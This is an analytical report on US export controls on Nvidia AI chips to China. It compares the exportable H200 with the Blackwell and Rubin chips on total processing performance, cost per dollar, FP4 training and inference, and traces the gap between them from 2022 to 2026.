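# How far Nvidia's China-approved chips trail its frontier chips, and the proposed Blackwell parts for China

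## Nvidia's chips and the export rules that sort them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that firms use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of those chips may be exported to China, and the ones it has allowed have been older or weaker than the chips American firms were buying. How far behind are the Nvidia chips that China may buy, and what would change if the US allowed newer ones?

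In early December 2026, the best Nvidia chip that US rules let a seller license for China is the H200, which is two generations behind the chips American customers are already receiving. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. Allowing China to buy more advanced chips could eliminate most of the US lead in new computing power. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, an Institute for Progress paper that argues against such sales, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if China could buy a cut-down Blackwell chip.

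This report measures the gap between Nvidia's frontier chip and its exportable chip. The frontier chip is the best Nvidia chip that American customers can buy in volume at a given date. The exportable chip is the best one that US rules or licences allow Nvidia to sell to China at that date, whether or not it is shipping any. Nvidia says it currently ships none. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper data centre products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

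### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A large model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent the user's text by the weights and adds up the products, performing many thousands of these operations at once. Training uses the same arithmetic on a much larger scale and also adjusts the weights.

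The multiplying happens on the processor die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. Nvidia's H100 has one die and its B300 has two. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die hold the weights, the input and the results. Engineers rate the die in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and the memory in bytes per second, and a chip can have a fast die but slow memory, or the reverse.

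The die usually limits training, while the memory usually limits running a finished model (inference), as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. As a rough example, if a model has 100 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every fragment of text it produces, the chip must read 100 billion bytes per fragment. The H200's memory delivers about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can make at most 48 passes through the model each second, however fast its die is. Operators serve many users in the same pass to get more text from each one, but this doesn't raise the limit on passes.

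Nvidia designed the H200 to ease the memory limit on the older H100. The two chips use the same die, so the H200's arithmetic is no faster. It runs models better only because it has six stacks of newer memory instead of five.

A chip's speed also depends on the number format it uses. It can store each number in 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but increases rounding error. It also reduces the data the chip has to fetch. The model in the example would shrink to 50 billion bytes in FP4, and the H200 could read all of it 96 times a second. Blackwell chips can calculate directly in FP4, whereas Hopper chips go no lower than FP8. This difference is smaller in practice than on a datasheet. IFP points out that a Hopper chip can hold weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which captures part of the gain, and that most training in December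 2025 probably did not use FP4.

Large models need more than one chip, so the links between chips matter too. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in servers of 8 and racks of 72, which data centres join into clusters of many thousands. Adamson and colleagues argue that countries should be compared by their clusters, because a buyer with weaker chips can often make up the difference by buying more of them. This is a serious argument against judging export rules by the power of a single chip, but it holds only to the extent that the buyer can pay for the extra chips, power them and link them well enough.

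### The generations in order

A generation is a family of Nvidia chips with a common architecture. Four matter here.

| Generation | Flagship | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 |
| Hopper | H100 (H200 followed in 2024) | 2022 |
| Blackwell | B300 | 2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin GPU, in the 72-chip Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2026 |

Nvidia used to release a new chip generation every two or three years and now releases one roughly every year, so a fixed export limit falls behind its newest chips faster than before.

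Rubin is shipping in volume. Deliveries began in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, for which Nvidia had forecast about $20 billion of Rubin sales, a fifth of its data centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. On 1 December Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, told a conference in Washington that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month to large cloud companies and newer AI cloud firms. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, converts that to about 72,000 chips a month, assuming every rack is the 72-chip model. The rack count comes from Nvidia, but Rubin would be the frontier chip by the definition above even if the true number were much lower.

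Rubin Ultra, a larger version of the same generation, comes next. Nvidia named the following generation Feynman at its developer conference in March 2025 and scheduled it for 2028. Rubin Ultra's timing is uncertain. Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, insisted in July 2026 that the roadmap was intact but did not address rumours that the Kyber NVL144 racks had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

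### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies export controls, sorts chips mainly by one number, total processing performance (TPP). The official definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

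TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. A datasheet figure in FLOP/s normally includes it already, so in practice one multiplies that figure, in trillions, by the number of bits. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second:

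1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800

In FP16, the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed on numbers twice as long, so the total is the same. BIS multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot get a chip under the threshold by quoting its speed in a different format. BIS also ignores the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros ("sparse" operations), and it uses the highest total when the formats give different ones.

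The B300, a Blackwell chip, leads the H100 by more in TPP than in FP8 speed. The figures in Adamson and colleagues imply a TPP of about 60,000 for the B300, which corresponds to 15,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so it performs about 5,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 40,000 (5,000 × 8). A B300 is therefore 3.8 times an H100 by the rules' measure, but about 2.5 times for a developer who works in FP8. Anyone who quotes the gap in TPP is assuming that the buyer can use FP4.

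A data centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, a threshold the A100 just exceeds at about 5,000. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. Modern chips are dense enough to need a licence at the lower TPP threshold. The H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

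BIS needs the second test because a designer could pass the first by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 line, and a Chinese buyer could link four of them to match the H100's processing performance. But each chip would still have the H100's performance density of 19.4, because it would have a quarter of the performance on a quarter of the area. To get under the 1,600 line, the designer would have to shrink each chip to about a tenth of an H100, and the buyer would have to pay for ten sets of packaging, memory and links.

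The other way to stay under the density limit is to spread the performance over more silicon, which is expensive. At a density of 5.92, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 needs 811 square millimetres, nearly the area of an H100 die, for less than a third of the H100's performance. Even a chip just under both limits would fall into a lower controlled tier, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

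The two tests also explain why published comparisons of these chips differ. The H100's performance is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit and almost 10 times the 1,600 limit. IFP uses the 1,600 limit, which is the right one for a chip this dense, though it gives a larger multiple than a reader who knows only the main threshold would expect.

TPP does not count a chip's memory, its links to other chips or the electricity it uses. (BIS controls HBM sold on its own under a separate paragraph, which excludes memory already packaged with a processor.) Nvidia markets Rubin on measures other than TPP. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new rack produces about ten times as much text per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor. A cut-down chip can therefore have a low TPP and still run models well if it has plenty of memory. The H20, a Hopper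 chip that Nvidia weakened to fit under the thresholds, was one such chip.

### What a licence is

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular exporter to send particular goods to particular customers. A chip over the threshold can be exported if its seller applies for a licence and gets one. The outcome depends largely on how the rules tell officials to review applications. Officials start from refusal under a presumption of denial, but weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for China, which in practice kept out every chip over the threshold.

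BIS can also write to a company to require a licence for a chip that is below every threshold, as it did with the H20 in 2025. Keeping a chip within the published limits therefore does not guarantee that Nvidia can keep selling it.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for China to case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the bureau named it as an example. The B300's TPP is too high in either number format. Chips above the older thresholds still need a licence, but an application has little chance unless the chip is below the January limits.

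The easier review comes with demanding conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent American laboratory must run tests in the United States on samples from every shipment. The Chinese customer must screen whoever uses the chips remotely. The easier review also covers only exports from the United States, so the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, has to pass through American territory on its way to China, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when it enters.

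Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the company's shipments of that product to users in the United States, and BIS describes the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so its permitted volume would be zero, even if its TPP were under 21,000. Changing the performance ceiling alone would therefore not let such a chip through.

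Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia then stopped those sales. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave no reason, AsiaOne reports, but Beijing had by then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The H200 is still the chip that US rules allow Nvidia to export to China, but Chinese restrictions may have limited sales in late 2026 as much as American ones.

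Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, this too can require a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies to advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on.

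## What it means for a chip to be generations behind

People who call the H200 two generations behind are counting architectures (Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin). That count doesn't show how much less work the older chip does or how much more a buyer must spend to get the same work done. Three other measures show some of this: the time since Nvidia released or replaced the chip, performance per chip, and performance per dollar for a whole cluster. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The H200 is one architecture behind the B300 and between one and two years older. It has between an eighth and two-fifths of the B300's arithmetic speed, and in FP8 training it delivers about 70 per cent of the B300's performance per dollar.

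### Architectures and dates

In *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defended H200 sales by arguing, correctly, that the H200 belongs to an architecture from 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best ones. But two chips of the same architecture can differ greatly in speed. Nvidia's H20 and H200 are both Hopper chips, and the H20 went on sale in early 2024, at about the time of the H200's release. The H20 performs 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, 15 per cent of the H200's 1,979 trillion.

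The steps between generations are also unequal. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Rubin as a "Blackwell kicker", a fairly small change to the same basic design. The evidence is that Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, whereas Blackwell cannot run Hopper's, so engineers had to rewrite them. By this standard the H200 is one large step and one small step behind Rubin. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will be another large step.

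How many years the H200 trails by depends on which dates are compared. Nvidia released it in March 2024. TechInsights' *Blackwell Ultra Emphasizes AI Inference* dated the B300 to the second half of 2025, while estimates from the research group Epoch AI put its first sales in the second quarter of that year. But American buyers have had something better than the H200 since late 2024, when Nvidia began selling the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip. By December 2026 that was about two years. Buyers switched to Blackwell quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025 they spent about $0.6 billion on H100s and H200s and $47.5 billion on GB200s and GB300s.

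### Performance per chip

The B300 runs slightly faster in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where it is usually called the GB300, than in an 8-chip server. The speeds below are for dense arithmetic and exclude the speed-up from sparsity, which the export rules also ignore.

| | H200 | B300 in 8-chip server | B300 in 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
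| FP4, trillion operations per second | not supported | 13,500 | 15,000 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 54,000 | 60,000 |
| FP8 speed relative to H200 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| TPP relative to H200 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| FP4 speed relative to H200's FP8 speed | 1 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 4.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 8 | 8 | 72 |

Nvidia's specifications support these numbers once the sparse figures are halved to give dense speeds. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion sparse FP8 operations per second, or 1,979 trillion dense. For the 72-chip rack, it lists 1,080,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, which is 15,000 trillion per chip, and 720,000 trillion sparse FP8 operations, which is 5,000 trillion dense per chip. The same calculation for the 8-chip server gives 13,500 trillion in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8 per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA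 B300* also gives 13,500 trillion for FP4. Comparing the H200's sparse FP8 speed with the dense speed of the rack's B300 would make the newer chip look only 1.3 times as fast, and the opposite mistake would make it look five times as fast.

The H200 has the same die as the H100, so the B300 leads it by the same ratios, 2.5 in FP8 and 3.8 in TPP. The ratio is 7.6 for work that can run entirely in FP4 on the B300, because the H200 would have to do that work in FP8. Nvidia advertises this as a 7.5-fold increase over the H100 and H200.

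Most of the FP8 gain comes from using more silicon. TSMC makes Hopper on its 4N process and Blackwell on 4NP, both of the 4-nanometre class. A Hopper chip has 80 billion transistors on one die, and a B300 has 208 billion on two. That is 2.6 times as many transistors for 2.5 times the FP8 speed, so Blackwell does no more FP8 arithmetic per transistor than Hopper. Its advances are in FP4, memory and the links between chips. For a buyer who needs only FP8 arithmetic, two or three H200s can replace one B300, which makes sense if they are cheap enough.

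### The cost of an equal cluster

In December 2025, IFP estimated that an H200 cluster gives about 70 per cent of a B300 cluster's training performance per dollar in FP8. Put the other way, a Chinese developer would pay about 50 per cent more than an American one for a training cluster of the same speed. (For the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip proposed for China, IFP put this premium at about 20 per cent.)

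IFP compared 8-chip servers and assumed that purchase prices differ in the same proportion as cloud rental prices. A B300 server rented for a median of $41.24 an hour and performed 36,000 trillion FP8 operations per second. An H200 server rented for $22.58 and performed 16,000 trillion, so it takes 2.25 of them to match one B300 server. IFP then used data on 41 clusters to divide the cost of the B300 cluster into 71 per cent for servers, 19 per cent for networking and 10 per cent for energy. If the B300 cluster costs 100, the H200 cluster costs:

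Servers: 71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) ≈ 87

Networking: 19 × 2.25 ≈ 43

Energy: 10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) ≈ 15

Total ≈ 145

The figures 10.2 and 15.1 are each server's power draw in kilowatts. The total is close to IFP's rounded premium of 50 per cent, which IFP calls a high-level estimate. About half of the extra cost is networking, because the H200 cluster has 2.25 times as many chips and IFP assumes each chip costs the same to connect.

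If the B300 could do all its training in FP4, one B300 server would match 6.75 H200 servers. The same calculation then gives about 436, so the H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as the B300 cluster. IFP's other figure, that the H200 gives about 20 per cent of the B300's performance per dollar, comes from this comparison.

Epoch AI's figures provide a check on IFP's estimates because they use chip purchase prices instead of server rents. By TPP, a GB300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 or H200. Converting to FP8 reduces this to about 1.55 times, so the Hopper chip gives 64 per cent as much per dollar. At FP4, it gives 21 per cent. Both percentages are close to IFP's, but partly by luck, since Epoch AI leaves out networking and energy. On IFP's rents, an H200 server considered alone gives 81 per cent as much per dollar as a B300 server. The H200 compares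 less favourably on Epoch AI's prices, and using them in IFP's calculation would raise the cluster premium to roughly 70 per cent. Epoch AI also prices the H200 as though it were an H100. A premium of 50 to 70 per cent is therefore a fairer reading of the 2025 prices than 50 per cent alone.

At IFP's rental prices, the H200 provides about 10 per cent more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300, so it is not at a disadvantage for work limited by memory.

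### Whether developers train in FP4

The H200 gives 70 per cent or 20 per cent of the B300's performance per dollar, depending on how much training developers can do in FP4. For the same reason, IFP's estimate of the US lead over China in computing power added in 2026, assuming no chip exports or smuggling, ranges from 21-fold to 49-fold.

As of December 2025, IFP had found no flagship model trained with FP4 arithmetic. OpenAI had used FP4 in training its open model GPT-OSS, but mixed it with more precise formats, which requires an Nvidia chip to use its FP8 circuits. Google and Anthropic were using Google and Amazon chips that cannot train in 4 bits. IFP's industry contacts were unsure whether anyone would make pure FP4 training work.

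Training in 4 bits is difficult because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Training adds up many tiny adjustments, and rounding errors can accumulate until the model stops improving. Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale factor, which fits the few available values to the range of numbers in that block. Nvidia's paper on the method, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), presents FP8 as widely adopted and FP4 as the next step.

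Nvidia has since taken that step with a large model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a 550-billion-weight model in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. To measure the effect of the lower precision, the researchers copied the model at three points in training, switched each copy to a 16-bit format called BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was on average less than 0.4 per cent worse than that of the BF16 copies. However, Nvidia did not use FP4 throughout, and kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers and several other components in higher precision.

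Those exceptions seem to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several FP4 methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. When they put every layer of the smaller model in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16, their best method completed a trillion tokens with a loss up to 1.2 per cent worse than full BF16 training. The ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A developer therefore can't rely on a short trial to show whether FP4 will work in a long training run.

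Nvidia researchers disagree somewhat about how mature FP4 is. Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (June 2026) that FP4 now supports training as well as inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. Agrusa and colleagues, several of whom also work at Nvidia, wrote that there was still "no definitive solution". There appears to be no published account of OpenAI, xAI or Meta training a flagship model with FP4 arithmetic. Nvidia has shown with its own model that this is possible at large scale, though it also has the most to gain from doing so.

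Even when FP4 training works, it is much less than three times as fast as FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speedup of only about 20 per cent over BF16 for a model with 4 billion weights, although a Blackwell chip's peak speed in FP4 is four to six times its BF16 speed. Only some of the multiplications ran in FP4, and the rest of the work went no faster. A larger model might gain more. As a rough upper estimate, a B300 that did 85 per cent of its training arithmetic in FP4 and 15 per cent in BF16 would finish about 1.7 times as fast as in FP8. The H200's performance per dollar would then fall from 70 per cent of the B300's to about 40 per cent. IFP's figure of 20 per cent depends on a training method that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

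### The 30-fold claim

The gap in inference is harder to measure. Nvidia has marketed the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 for running models, chip for chip. IFP objects to the conditions of the test behind that figure. Nvidia used a large mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange data constantly. The test also required fast replies to each user, which left little time for those exchanges.

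IFP divides the 30 by three factors:

- **Number format (2).** Nvidia ran the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8.
- **Links (3.5).** Nvidia's fast connection between chips, NVLink, joins 72 GB200s but only 8 H200s. In Nvidia's test, the H200's output fell from 24 to 17 tokens per second when the group grew past 8 chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 past 16, and from 5.5 to 3 past 32. Together, these drops leave 29 per cent of the original performance.
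- **Price (2.5).** H200s are cheaper, so a buyer can have more of them for the same money.

That leaves 30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5), or an advantage of about 1.7 per dollar.

The price factor looks too high. At IFP's rental prices, a server with B200s, the version of the GB200 for 8-chip servers, costs about 1.6 times as much to rent as an H200 server. Epoch AI's chip prices imply a ratio of about 1.4 for the GB200. With a factor of 1.6, the remaining advantage would be 2.7. The factor for links also favors the H200, because it assumes that buyers could link H200s in large groups. Nvidia once offered a system of 256 linked Hopper chips but no longer appears to sell it. IFP's suggestion that Chinese engineers might be able to restore this capability is speculative.

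IFP gives separate estimates for H200s in groups of 8. For large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, industry experts told IFP that the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar than Nvidia's frontier chips. For work where users can wait, Nvidia's tests showed the frontier chips with a 5-fold advantage per chip instead of a 30-fold one, and IFP concluded that the H200 was about equal to them per dollar.

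Results from 2026 favour Blackwell more strongly. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from the first quarter in which Blackwell Ultra, the family that includes the B300, produced tokens at up to 35 times lower cost than Hopper in work that needs very fast replies. Cost per token already accounts for price, so this is seven times the top of IFP's range of 1 to 5. The 35-fold figure is a maximum, and the largest ratios tend to occur at speeds the older system can barely reach. Software improvements raised Blackwell Ultra's output on one widely used test model by as much as 2.7 times in six months, with no change to the chips. IFP's estimate is probably now too low for fast interactive services. For slow bulk work, the H200's memory bandwidth per dollar still keeps it competitive with the B300.

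Arithmetic speed alone leaves out much of the difference between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Linking chips into large groups matters much less for training than for running agents. IFP's contacts expected the lack of such groups to hurt training only in the very largest clusters, those with well over 100,000 chips.

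### Power, and what Rubin adds

A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can't make up for slower chips by buying more. An operator with 100 megawatts for servers, not counting cooling, could run about 9,800 H200 servers or 6,600 B300 servers. The H200s would provide only two-thirds as much FP8 performance as the B300s. In FP4, the B300s' lead would grow to more than fourfold.

The H200's inefficiency matters more to a buyer short of power than to one short of money. Energy is only 10 per cent of the cost in IFP's cluster, so the inefficiency is a modest expense where electricity is plentiful. ITIF argues that China has plentiful electricity because it has invested heavily in generating capacity. An American company waiting for a grid connection has a stronger reason to buy the newest chip, even at a high price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that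 leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so the handicap grows with the age of the chip.

IFP made its comparison before Rubin was shipping. Ibarra and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a Rubin chip costs its operator $3.57 an hour, against $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Even so, for inference at up to 100 tokens per second per user, each token cost about 1.5 times as much on a GB200 as on Rubin, and at 200 tokens per second about 3 times as much. Nvidia's claim of a tenfold gain per megawatt is based on a comparison with a GB200 running software from 2025. Against a GB300 with current software, Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at ordinary speeds and four times as much at 200 tokens per second.

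The Rubin results are early, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. They come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack with an older model. They cover only inference, so they don't show how Rubin and the H200 compare per dollar in training. If the H200 roughly matched the GB200 per dollar on slow inference, as IFP estimated, it would now trail the frontier chip by about 1.5 times on slow inference and by much more on fast services.

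### How long an older chip stays useful

American companies kept using Hopper chips well after they stopped buying them. OpenAI trained and ran GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on both Hopper and GB200 systems, according to Eassa's *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*. That month, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters used mainly Hopper chips.

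Epoch AI measured how long chips last at the frontier, counting from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training computation. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and the figures may be too low because Epoch AI left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, which removes designs that may turn out to last longest. Publication delays make the figures slightly too high, since companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

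The median gives an end date of 2026 if counted from the H100's release in 2022, and early 2028 if counted from the H200's own release. The earlier date is the better guide to the H200's useful life for training, because the two chips have the same processor die, but the H200's newer memory should keep it useful for inference for longer. Nvidia's faster release schedule may shorten these periods for American companies. A Chinese developer who cannot buy Blackwell would compare the H200 with domestic chips. IFP estimated in December 2025 that the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's best chip, and that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

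## How far exportable chips have trailed, 2022 to 2026

In late 2022, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China matched its frontier chip in TPP. Three years later, the frontier chip had about 25 times the TPP of the best exportable one. A rule in January 2026 cut that ratio to less than 4, but by December 2026 it had risen to almost 9. US rules caused the sharpest changes, in both directions. The other changes happened because Nvidia kept releasing faster chips for American customers while the limit for China stayed the same.

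In the table, "months behind" counts from when American customers could first buy an Nvidia chip with a higher TPP than the exportable one.

| Date | What had changed | Exportable chip (TPP) | Frontier chip (TPP) | Architectures behind | Months behind | TPP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | October 2022 controls | A800 (4,992) | A100 (4,992) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring 2023 | Nvidia released the H800 | H800 (15,832) | H100 (15,832) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
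| Early 2024 | October 2023 controls | H20 (2,368) | H100 (15,832) | 0 | about 45 | 6.7 |
| Early 2025 | GB200 on sale | H20 (2,368) | GB200 (40,000) | 1 | about 57 | 17 |
| April to July 2025 | US stopped H20 sales | None of this class | GB200 (40,000) | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | US licensed the H20 | H20 (2,368) | GB200 (40,000) | 1 | about 63 | 17 |
| November 2025 | B300 on sale in volume | H20 (2,368) | B300 (60,000) | 1 | about 66 | 25 |
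| January 2026 | H200 decision and BIS rule | H200 (15,832) | B300 (60,000) | 1 | about 13 | 3.8 |
| December 2026 | Rubin shipping in volume | H200 (15,832) | Rubin (about 140,000) | 2 | about 24 | 8.8 |

Nvidia rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for training and half as many in FP8, which gives a TPP of 140,000 either way. It also quotes 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for inference, but that speed depends on hardware that compresses the data. If BIS counted the higher speed, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000, nearly 13 times the H200's.

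### From the A800 to the H20

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a link speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. To comply, Nvidia kept its chips' TPP and slowed their links. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, which followed in early 2023, was an H100 with 400 instead of 900. There was no gap in TPP except for a few months when Americans had the H100 and China had only the A800.

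Slower links slow down large training clusters, because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers could work around much of the loss. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by replacing the link test with the performance density test. The A800 and H800 then needed export licences, which BIS would refuse by default. The amendments took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

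Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits almost exactly. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where one part of the lower controlled tier begins. Its density is 2.9 (2,368 divided by a die area of 814 square millimetres), just under the 3.2 at which chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more become controlled. The H100's lead in TPP over the best exportable chip went from nothing to 6.7-fold. The rule caused all of this change, because the H100 was still the best chip American customers could buy in volume.

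How far the H20 lagged depended on its use. It had the same architecture as the H100 but less arithmetic power than the A100, which had been sold in the US since 2020. Its memory bandwidth was 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's 3.35. A Chinese company that mainly ran finished models could therefore do well with H20s, but one training a large model needed nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic power of one H100.

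Over the next two years the gap widened, although the export limits did not change. The GB200 raised the ratio to 17 and the B300 raised it to 25. The second increase applied only to FP4 work, because the two Blackwell chips are equally fast in FP8.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which left China with weaker Nvidia cards derived from graphics chips. The administration reversed itself in July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The reversal restored the old gap, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20. Colette Kress told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the latest quarter.

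### The January 2026 ceiling

In November 2025 the White House refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. On 8 December President Trump announced that the administration would instead permit sales of a faster Hopper chip, the H200, and of AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put the policy into its rule of 15 January 2026. The fee became a tariff, effective the same day, on chips that enter the United States for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

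The rule's two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, seem to be based on AMD's MI325X. That chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it only just qualifies. The H200's TPP is three-quarters of the limit. Nvidia's next chip up, the B200, has a TPP of 36,000, which is far above the limit.

Besides its conditions on American supply, laboratory testing and export volume, the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security contains details that affect how much China can gain:

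- **The 50 per cent cap on exports is cumulative.** It is half of all the units shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. American buyers have largely moved on from Hopper, so the number of H200s that Nvidia may export will hardly grow.
- **Military users may not have the chips or rent time on them.** The exporter must list the intended remote users in China and six other countries.
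- **Cloud providers may not freely pass on models trained on the chips.** They need permission from BIS to transfer the weights to any user whom the licence does not name.
- **The easier review stops at China's borders.** Alibaba can seek H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou with some hope of success, but BIS would presume denial if Alibaba wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in its press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule allowing those sales narrowed the legal gap in total processing performance (TPP) from 25-fold to 3.8-fold, more than any other decision since 2022. BIS has not changed the ceiling since, and Rubin has more than doubled the gap. The gap will keep growing with each Nvidia release unless BIS raises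 the ceiling, which several proposals would have it do on a schedule.

### What Washington approved and what reached China

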